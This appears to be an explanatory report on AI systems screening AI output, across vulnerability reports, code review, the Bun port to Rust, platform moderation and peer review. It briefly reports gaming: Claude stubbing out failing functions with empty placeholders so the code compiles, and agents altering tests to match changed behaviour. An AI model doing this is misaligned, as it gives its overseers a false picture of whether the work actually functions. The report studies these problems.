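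The Node.js maintainer uses an AI agent to review the 20 to 40 reports he receives each week, almost all of them written by AI. The agent fetches each report from HackerOne, and he repeatedly challenges its conclusions. The result is usually a long explanation, addressed to the submitter's AI, of why the reported behaviour is not a vulnerability in Node.js. Less often, the agent convinces him that the problem is real. He gives a report much more attention if he notices a human behind it.

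This meets all three conditions of the pattern. The maintainer complains that persistent reporters, and increasingly their AIs, escalate until he gives way, so each reply may prompt another. He has raised his standard of proof after accepting too many false positives. The higher standard protects his time, but he does not estimate how many real vulnerabilities he might reject as a result. Arguing with the agent is probably the best safeguard in the arrangement, but it takes up some of the time the agent saves.

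Debian, which maintains tens of thousands of software packages, is considering a more conventional filter. Linux Journal's *Debian Experiments with AI-Assisted Bug Triage* describes tools that would detect duplicates, summarise long reports, estimate severity and send each bug to the right maintainer. The article presents this as an early exploration with no results so far. Detecting duplicates seems the safest of these tasks, since a maintainer can check the tool's answer by comparing the two reports. A wrong severity estimate is harder to notice because it may put a serious report at the bottom of the queue.

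In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, three in four maintainers said they use AI to vet code changes (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Platforms such as HackerOne also use AI to filter AI-written reports. Shubham Shah, an established security researcher, told Help Net Security that reports of real flaws now wait much longer for attention. He no longer expects to send original research to programmes that cannot distinguish him from someone with no credibility. If others do the same, the programmes will lose some of their best reports because of the filters.

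### An invented flaw in the national database

An error can also pass through several systems without anyone examining it. In August 2026 the security firm JFrog traced 55 entries in the CVE catalogue to a single GitHub repository and found that 54 were made up by AI, including supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program. Somebody had posted the whole batch within days. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the fake entries reached the US government's official vulnerability database.

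By then the claims looked far more trustworthy than they had in the repository, because they now had catalogue numbers and entries in a government database, one with the maximum severity score of 10. None of this added any evidence. The process was worse than one with correlated errors, because each stage relied on the one before and apparently none included a check.

Automated tools read the database to decide which software needs repair. Constantin thinks the AI agents that people now trust to fix real bugs are the most likely to be misled. An agent that treated an invented entry as real might write a patch for a flaw that does not exist, and somebody would then have to review it.

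People can waste time even on genuine vulnerability entries. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, describes a meeting with IT staff from a large US power infrastructure company. Their scanner had matched a file on a Windows computer to known curl vulnerabilities, and they wanted curl's developers to upgrade the file. The developers could not help, because another application had installed it and only the people who built that application could safely replace it.

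### From finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before such tools became common. The project has found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the bottleneck is now patching them rather than finding them.

Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security products. An AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan, before any fixes. The half hour is an assumption, and the company has a commercial interest in the comparison. Even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

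At curl, the bottleneck is assessing reports, because fixes are quick to write. After curl publishes a fix, the makers of phones, cars and televisions still have to install it, which Stenberg expects to take even longer. During that delay, attackers can use the same AI tools to look for flaws.

### What is an outside report worth?

Google paid up to $31,337 for a security report about open-source software until autumn 2026, when it suspended the programme. It had found the vast majority of automated submissions invalid, and it promised news of a redesigned programme in the first quarter of 2027, according to Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*. Google's other reward programmes remain open. At curl, which no longer pays for reports, invented ones had practically disappeared by autumn 2026. The contrast supports Stenberg's original suspicion that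 money attracts junk reports, though two programmes are not enough to prove it.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, doubts that projects still owe outside vulnerability reports special treatment. Maintainers are free to ignore an ordinary bug report. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that vulnerability reports used to be different because the reporter offered a rare insight into the code and silence until a fix was ready, both of which maintainers needed to protect their users. In return, maintainers owed the reporter a prompt answer and public credit.

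Valsorda thinks AI has made security reports from outsiders, and keeping those reports secret, much less valuable. Maintainers can run the same models and get roughly the same findings, and so can attackers, so secrecy protects users less than it did. Maintainers lack the time to work out which findings are real. Strangers' reports don't help with that, because looking for real findings in them is about as productive as looking in a model's output. Valsorda would put the time into triage, quick repairs and prevention, including AI analysis of every code change. He at first thought curl's summer pause went too far, but found he couldn't argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

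curl's figures fit the claim that the two sources are about equally productive. The team confirmed 15% to 16% of outside reports in spring 2026. It accepted one of five vulnerabilities from Mythos and five of 45 from Anthropic's scanning service. A week-long review by an engineer from Trail of Bits, apparently using OpenAI's models, produced 22 issues, of which curl had confirmed one by the time of Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. These are small numbers, and by November curl had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

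The serious flaw found in curl in September is evidence against Valsorda's view. Several AI tools had already checked the code repeatedly, but it took an outsider with a new scanner to find the flaw. Valsorda allows for a delay of one to three months before everyone has equally good models. If he is right about the delay, the special value of an outside report is now only that maintainers learn of a flaw sooner, which is still useful when the flaw is that serious.

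In *Needle problem?*, Casey Ellis (2026), who helped to build the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, defends the people who triage reports. Their job is harder than frustrated researchers tend to assume. Obvious junk is quick to close, but Ellis points out that a plausible report can take a skilled person an hour to disprove. Bugcrowd and others designed their queues to almost never reject a real vulnerability. A false positive wastes an hour, but rejecting a real flaw leaves it unfixed and may drive away the researcher, and the next person to find it might not report it.

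Ellis still believes in that principle but thinks the queues built on it can no longer keep up. He cites figures from a talk about Microsoft, which now receives around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%. That is still about 2,400 such reports a month. Reviewing them at an hour or more each would occupy about 15 engineers full time. At the old volume, even the peak share would have taken only about 420 hours a month.

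He regards limits on who may submit reports as a temporary measure at best, because a vulnerability is a risk no matter who finds it. He would prefer to give researchers better training and tools. This might improve the reports, but curl's experience suggests that good reports can overwhelm a team too.

curl's latest policy takes something from both views. Since 26 October, people must report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where other researchers can spot duplicates and volunteers can help to assess and fix them. Reports of serious flaws remain private. Attackers get a slightly longer opportunity to exploit the minor ones, which Stenberg accepts because the damage they can do is limited. He does not expect the change to reduce the work that each report needs, only to spread it among more people, and he has warned that it may not be the last change curl has to make.

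## What happens when AI reviews code that AI wrote?

In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a program. Its best-known purpose is to find defects. It also spreads knowledge, because reviewers have to understand a change to judge it, and team members learn how the whole system fits together by reading each other's changes. Finally, it establishes who is responsible, since the person who approves a change has to answer for it if it fails.

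*Agentic Code Review* (2026), a programmer's essay, describes the spread of knowledge through code review as a side effect that few teams planned. Writing code was slow, so reviewers could keep up, and they learned the system as they went.

An AI reviewer can find defects without helping the team understand the code or making anyone responsible for it. If one AI agent writes a faulty change, a second spots the fault and the first corrects it, the code is better but nobody on the team knows more about it. Someone still has to answer for the code, and they know less about it than if they had reviewed it themselves.

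A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand must first understand it, or the change will probably not work, as Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. But when an AI-written change has already passed its tests, nothing forces the reviewer to understand it, so reviewers must judge for themselves whether they do. Psychologists have found that people overrate how well they can explain mechanisms such as sewing machines and can openers, and Spinellis suspects that the same is true of code.

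### Anthropic's review agents

Anthropic's model, Claude, writes most of the company's code and also reviews it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure counts only lines in production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

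In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But the number of lines matters a great deal to reviewers, since a useless line takes as long to read as a useful one.

Anthropic began selling its review system in March 2026. By then output per engineer had tripled in a year, and many pull requests got only a quick look. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes how the system works:

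1. When someone opens a pull request, several AI agents search it for bugs in parallel.
2. Agents check the suspected bugs and discard false positives.
3. They rank the remaining bugs by severity, then post a summary and comments beside the lines concerned.

Large or complex changes get more agents. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Only a person can approve a change.

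The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the system. The agents found issues in 31% of pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines and in 84% of those with more than 1,000, where they found an average of 7.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

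### What the figures measure

The share of changes that receive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but the AI reviewer writes many of those comments, so the rise does not show that people read more of the code. They might even read less, if engineers take the absence of AI warnings as a reason to approve.

The figure of under 1% measures false alarms, not missed bugs, so a reviewer that reported ten of a hundred bugs and nothing else would have a perfect score. Engineers may also ignore a trivial comment without marking it as wrong.

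A retrospective test gives better evidence on missed bugs. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. That is a real improvement, because these bugs had already got past the checks in place at the time and were probably harder to find than most.

But Anthropic says its engineers wrote the faulty code, so the test mostly measures how well AI reviews human work. Claude might do worse at reviewing code written by Claude if it tends to miss the same kinds of mistakes that it makes.

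A large rise in output could also outweigh the improvement. If incidents rose in proportion to the amount of code, eight times as much code would lead to more than five times as many incidents as before, even with a reviewer that prevented a third of them. Better code would cause fewer incidents. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

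Some of the evidence for that improvement also depends on AI judging AI. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged which attempts succeeded. Engineers correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago, probably because its work has improved. But engineers who looked less closely would also make fewer corrections.

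An experiment with other companies' tools suggests that a single AI reviewer misses a lot. *Agentic Code Review* describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 distinct places in the code, of which 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. If most of the findings were real, each tool found on average only about a quarter of what the four found together. The essay sensibly recommends using two tools of different design. But the small overlap does not rule out correlated errors, because the count leaves out any bug that all four missed.

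### How much do people still review?

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company does not publish how much of the code its engineers read. Outsiders can measure review in public repositories instead.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, proposes testing whether developers understand their own work. It examines 2,135 open-source repositories, of which 1,278 belonged to 179 AI developers and the rest were AI projects at 45 larger organisations. The paper compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026.

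For each merged pull request, they checked whether a person other than the author had reviewed it within eight weeks. If so, they counted the comments human reviewers left on specific lines, up to 20 per reviewer.

| Pull requests | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
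| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People still review most ordinary pull requests, but they leave less than half as many comments per line as they used to. The decline also appears in code with no detectable AI use, though some of that code is probably AI-written too, because many tools leave no trace.

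Comments per line fell mostly because pull requests got longer. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the monthly totals imply that human reviewers left about 1.45 comments on each one they reviewed in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, about a quarter fewer. Over the same period, the average length of those pull requests grew by about 65%, from roughly 370 changed lines to 600. Reviewers' attention to each pull request may therefore have fallen much less than the table suggests, but they now have more code to cover in each one.

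Comments are also an imperfect measure of how much code people read. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would read anyway, and an AI reviewer may have dealt with the small problems before a person looked. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline only suggests reduced attention.

The last row covers 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators", meaning accounts that use automation to submit pull requests in bulk, but the researchers selected the accounts by volume and did not establish whether they used AI. These accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%. People still reviewed 44% of the accounts' pull requests in June 2026 in repositories that were active throughout, so most of the overall fall to 20% happened in projects that were new or had recently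 become busier.

Companies seem to be skipping reviews more often. In March 2026, Faros AI, which sells analytics software to engineering teams, published data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Agentic Code Review* reports that when teams moved from low to high AI use, merges with no review rose by 31.3%. Pull requests were 51% larger, and the median review took more than five times as long. Teams with mature engineering practices fared no better than the others.

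The 31.3% is a relative increase. If it refers to the share of merges that were unreviewed, a team that used to merge 10% of its changes without review would now merge about 13% that way. If it refers to the number of unreviewed merges, some of the rise reflects more merging overall. Faros also benefits commercially when companies worry about this. But its figures are consistent with the study of a single company described earlier, where people reviewed a shrinking share of pull requests.

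Academic studies of pull requests written by AI agents are less clear. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests in popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and the remaining 16% had some visible human involvement.

In repositories that received pull requests from both AI agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The low rate for agents' code therefore doesn't look like a collapse of human oversight. Maintainers may also read a change and approve it without leaving a comment.

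However, about 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Someone who tells an agent to fix a test is supervising it but may not have read the code, so a count of human comments can overstate how much people evaluated it.

AI review of AI-written code is growing fast. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents from January 2024 to mid-April 2026, of which 8.8% had at least one AI review. The number with an AI review rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

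In more than four fifths of the cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. Three of the four products that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare left 58% to 65% more comments on their own pull requests than on those of other products. A small number of heavily commented pull requests account for much of the difference, and the two groups also differed in other ways. The study cannot show whether the comments were correct or which bugs the reviewers missed. The researchers suggest planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and testing whether a reviewer built on a different model catches more of them.

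People who review AI-written code may have to spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. More rounds don't necessarily take more time, but this suggests that AI can increase the effort each review needs as well as the number of reviews.

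### A million lines in eleven days

Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) recounts how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising. The translation used up to 64 copies of Claude at once and cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

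Bun's existing tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the new program the same way as the old one. On Linux, the suite ran about 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version after he had confirmed that the tests were really running and every test had passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. The problems they caught included memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible.

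Sumner read the translation guide, monitored the agents' output, checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies, and compared "a lot of the code" with the original. He could not have read it all, because the final change added just over a million lines, and finishing them in 11 eight-hour days would have meant reading about three lines a second.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, Claude once got the program to compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

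The port introduced 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before stopped working, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs found in the old one. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an essential step sat inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of the version shipped to users. Reading the code might not have helped much here, because the Zig and Rust lines look almost identical.

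The port is strong evidence that tests and AI review can replace most line-by-line reading in a project like this one, but weaker evidence that people can keep understanding code they have not read. Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old, and that anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust version. This is plausible, because he wrote the first version of Bun himself and asked for a close translation. But that means the team's understanding came from years of work on the old code, which they would not have with a program that AI wrote from scratch.

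An AI reviewer would also lack an independent set of tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI for code, so the AI usually writes both. If it misunderstood the request, it can build the same misunderstanding into the tests. Someone has to check that the tests reflect what the user wanted, which replaces one kind of review with another. Agents also sometimes change how a program behaves and then alter the test to match, so *Agentic Code Review* recommends reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code.

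### Who answers for the code?

Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, thinks that reading can't be automated away while people remain responsible for the result. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) compares software to the British textile industry, where faster weaving caused a shortage of yarn and faster spinning then caused a shortage of fibre. AI has made writing code fast, so review is now the bottleneck. AI can also speed up review and turn customers' complaints directly into fixes, to the point where people just rubber-stamp the results each morning.

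Ronacher objects that machines cannot be held accountable. If a person must be accountable for what machines produce, that person has to understand it, which limits how fast the machines can usefully produce it. He thinks AI has not changed this, because he was already the bottleneck before it arrived. For now, he proposes accepting fewer changes instead.

*Agentic Code Review* proposes giving AI much more of the reading. AI reviewers catch bugs that people overlook and do not tire, and there is already too much code for people to read every line. The essay cites Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans for the agents in advance and has an automated system check their work before it is merged.

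Chen therefore knows what each change should do and why, but may not know how the code might fail, which is also part of understanding it. That may be acceptable for one person's projects. The essay advises against copying the method in a large team with many users. It recommends that people there still review the code that could do the most damage and check samples of the rest. It also suggests that agents record what they were trying to do and which options they rejected, so that reviewers don't have to guess. Such a record would help reviewers follow the code, but it wouldn't show whether the change was worth making.

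The weakest step in Ronacher's argument is from responsibility to understanding, because people often answer for work they have not inspected. In his own example of the textile mills, responsibility for bad cloth passed from the weaver to the factory, which simply replaced the cloth. A software company could likewise accept liability for code nobody has read, and pay for the damage or have AI write a replacement. Ronacher accepts that responsibility might move upwards in this way, but does not see how it would happen.

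The factory's solution works when customers can easily see the fault and the company can cheaply fix it. That is true of bad cloth and of a misplaced button on a screen, but not of a flaw that exposes medical records, because correcting the program cannot make the records private again. For code that can do such harm, accepting liability is a poor substitute for having someone who understands, before the code ships, how it could fail.

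## What happens when platforms and journals use AI to screen AI-made content?

For more than twenty years, email providers have used software to sort the millions of messages that spammers' software sends, and nobody reads most of those messages. Email still works even though spam has at times made up most of the messages sent worldwide.

It helps that most mistakes do little harm. An advert that gets through wastes a second or two of the reader's time, and a message filtered by mistake can usually be found in a spam folder. The recipient is also the best judge of whether a message is unwanted, and each click on "spam" or "not spam" gives the filter another example to learn from. The provider's staff don't need to know what the latest spam is about. Some mistakes are serious, such as a job offer nobody sees or a convincing fraud that gets through, but they are rare enough that people tolerate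 them.

Social media platforms have fewer of these advantages. When a platform removes a post, it disappears for everyone, and the author cannot retrieve it from a folder. A post wrongly left up may harm someone who never sees it, such as the person it impersonates. The rules also depend on context. The same clip of a bombing can be propaganda in one post and news in another, so somebody has to understand the purpose of the rule to apply it correctly.

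### From classifier to appeal

The details differ between platforms, but a post typically goes through these steps:

1. A *classifier*, a model trained on past decisions, scores the post for each type of violation. The platform automatically removes posts with very high scores and leaves most of the others up. Doubtful posts and those that users report go into a queue.
2. A large language model compares the queued post with the written rules. It either closes the case or passes it on.
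3. A human reviewer decides the remaining cases.
4. The author can appeal to the platform. In the EU, users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, as Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and also hears complaints about posts that a platform left up.

The first step has been automatic for years, but the second is newer. In 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used language models to take posts out of the human review queue when it was sure they broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. This triage could clear posts but not remove them.

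AI has since taken over much of the third step. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests that year, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta reportedly wants AI to do more than 90% of the review work for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

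It is less clear who decides appeals. When Meta (2026) announced its plans in March, it said people would still play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. But *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) retells a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for fraud. A week after she appealed, it refused and ruled out any further review. The article describes the appeal as automated. Meta replied that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about, which does not explain who, if anyone, read the appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

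AI can also label the data that trains the next classifier. Human reviewers traditionally supplied these labels, so when a language model does it instead, the classifier can learn the model's mistakes. In 2023, OpenAI described a process in which GPT-4 labels posts according to a written policy, experts clarify the policy where they disagree with the labels, and a smaller model can then learn from the results. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people train its models, but it doesn't say how many of the labels they supply.

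Meta labels samples of content to estimate how common rule-breaking material is after screening, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would now help. The estimate depends heavily on who does the labelling. Late in 2025 the estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If the model that labels the samples misses the same violations as the models that screen posts, the estimate will make the platform look cleaner than it is.

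### Fewer moderators, more automatic removals

In January 2025, Meta said that scanning for every kind of violation had led to too many mistakes, and it narrowed its automated scanning to serious matters such as terrorism and fraud. But by March 2026 it planned to use more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside contractors. The first people to lose their work were mostly contractors whose agreements Meta did not renew, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

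TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would cut hundreds of moderators in London, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). In July 2026 it cut trust and safety staff for the second year in a row, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that about 300 workers there were to lose their jobs even after TikTok created 320 new posts.

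TikTok has to publish the number of moderators who cover the EU. Social Media Today (2026) reports that this number fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, although it rose by 64 between the last two reports. AI did not take all the lost jobs, since *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok and Meta are also moving part of the work elsewhere.

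TikTok's worldwide figures show how quickly it automated removals. The table uses TikTok's reports for three quarters, as covered by The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, IT-Online and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

| | April–June 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 189 million | 184 million | 188 million |
| Share of all uploads | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
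| Removals credited to automation | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| Other removals | 25 million | 6 million | 5 million |
| Videos reinstated | 7.4 million | 8.8 million | 6.3 million |

In one year, the number of TikTok removals not credited to automation fell by about 80%. Reinstatements did not rise overall. This is mildly reassuring, but reinstatements reflect only the mistakes that TikTok acknowledged.

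The number of removals also stayed flat while uploads grew by roughly half, from about 27 billion to 42 billion. The removal count doesn't show whether people posted a smaller share of rule-breaking videos, TikTok changed what it removes, or its systems missed more.

YouTube's automated systems have also flagged most of the videos it removes for years. Because a flag is not a final decision, this does not show how much of the judging YouTube has automated.

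None of these figures separates AI-made posts from the rest. Some of the load certainly comes from AI. Meta, for example, broke up a Russian network that targeted sub-Saharan Africa with AI-generated content posing as grassroots news. But platforms were overwhelmed long before generative AI, so their experience is better evidence about what AI screening does at a huge scale than about how much work AI output creates.

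### How often is the AI wrong?

Meta publishes its *enforcement precision*, the share of its removals that it judges correct. In the third quarter of 2025, this was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Social Media Today. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the figures at around 91% and 92% by mid-2026. Instagram's removals therefore seem to have become more accurate as Meta automated more of the work, though about one in twelve was still a mistake.

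Prevalence is a better measure of the violations a platform misses than precision, which leaves them out. The estimated prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement. The fall is a good sign if the AI that now helps to measure prevalence is reliable.

TikTok's figure for the EU is higher. The company said 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. In the following six months, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. At the same accuracy, more than two million of those automated removals would have been wrong.

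Appeals offer a check from outside the company's own quality control. EU users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

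These rates probably overstate how often platforms get decisions wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The number of reversals probably understates the number of mistakes, since many people never appeal. Neither figure separates AI decisions from human ones, so neither can show which are worse.

In Meta's internal tests, its language models made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff on average and caught 10% more violations. The difference was much larger for adult sexual solicitation, where the AI caught twice as many violations as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, none of which any review team had caught.

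Outsiders can't check these results because Meta has not published enough detail, such as how many posts it tested or where human reviewers did better. The AI could do worse in some categories despite an average gain of 13%. A 15% rise in the number of decisions would also cancel out that gain.

AI screening probably still makes mistakes when meaning depends on context. Earlier automated tools sometimes struggled with satire and with changes in everyday language. Meta says its new systems handle slang and coded language much better, which is plausible given how far language models have improved. Still, Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that TikTok removed a fact-checker's video about avoiding misinformation on the conflict in the Middle East. TikTok cited violent and criminal behaviour and rejected the appeal, failing to distinguish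 between discussing a conflict and promoting one. Full Fact does not establish whether a person or a machine made either decision.

Wrong decisions also create work for the people they affect, and Meta's review costs don't include that work. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts because of alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent in identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but had no success until the New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

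### What moderators know

The case for automating moderation is stronger than the case for automating code review, because people could never have looked at everything. TikTok users published 42.2 billion videos in one quarter, and watching thirty seconds of each in that time would take more than 650,000 people working full time. Automation is also fast. TikTok removed 92.7% of the offending videos within a day and 99.5% before any user reported them.

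AI screening can serve people whom human review largely neglected. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. The systems can also apply a rule the same way to everyone, which is hard for thousands of contractors in different countries.

Because AI screening is consistent, a fault in it affects everyone at once. Human reviewers make plenty of mistakes, but they don't all start making the same one at the same time. In late 2025, a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

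The best reason to automate moderation is that the work can harm the people who do it. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, told Elton that the material included child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. A machine that recognises such a video can spare someone from watching it. Keeping people in that work just to preserve their expertise would be hard to justify.

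But besides removing posts, moderators learn what to allow by making decisions, because written rules cannot anticipate every case. They may notice a new code word or kind of scam before the rules cover it. Ouazar describes them as protecting the public from what gets past the algorithm. If they leave, the company keeps its written rules but has fewer people who can say how those rules apply to a new kind of case.

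Meta's plan depends on experienced reviewers. The company compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers before letting the system make real decisions, and it says it will strengthen its own team of specialists while cutting outside contractors. This should work well for a few years. After that, Meta will need new specialists and will have fewer reviewers to recruit them from.

A platform could keep some of this knowledge by having people review random samples of what the AI removed and what it left up. Some reviewers would still see terrible things, but far fewer people would be exposed than before, and the platform could rotate the work and pay for proper support.

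### AI-written papers and AI-written reviews

In scholarly publishing, reviewers have started handing their work to AI, often without the editors' knowledge. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and used it to check all of the conference's roughly 75,000 reviews. The same analysis found that only about 1% of the submitted papers were fully AI-generated, although many more contained some AI-written text.

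An AI detector is itself an AI system that can make mistakes, but if it had wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written reviews, that would account for only about 600 of the 16,000 it flagged. A bigger limitation is that it examines only the wording, so it can't distinguish a reviewer who read the paper carefully, formed an opinion and asked a model to write it up from one who uploaded the paper and copied out the answer.

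Conferences ask several people to review each paper so that one person's blind spot matters less. If the AI-written reviews were spread at random and each paper had four reviews, about a fifth of the papers would have received at least two AI-written ones. If the same model wrote both, the editors would have had something closer to one opinion than two.

There is also evidence that peer review is letting AI errors through. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at USENIX Security and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Requiring two suspect references makes it less likely that a paper is counted because of one garbled citation. The references are described as "probably" invented because one that nobody can find might still exist somewhere obscure.

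A larger analysis suggests that the problem extends beyond computer science. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online archives and found about 147,000 invented citations in 2025 alone. That is a small fraction of all references, but a false citation can spread, and it looks more trustworthy once a respected journal or conference has published it, just as invented vulnerabilities did once they had official catalogue numbers.

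Software is well suited to checking whether a reference exists, because it can search the catalogues and a person can quickly confirm what it finds. Dougherty and Kiesler, who have both run conferences and edited journals, are developing such a check for papers before they go to reviewers. Somebody would still have to read each reference to find out whether it supports the claim attached to it.

Judging a paper's quality is harder, and people are not very reliable at it either. In a NeurIPS experiment, two committees independently assessed the same 166 papers and disagreed about 43 of them. An AI reviewer might well be more consistent, but it could still overlook the same kind of flaw every time. Dougherty and Kiesler also cite large-scale evidence that AI feedback overlaps with human feedback but tends to be more generic.

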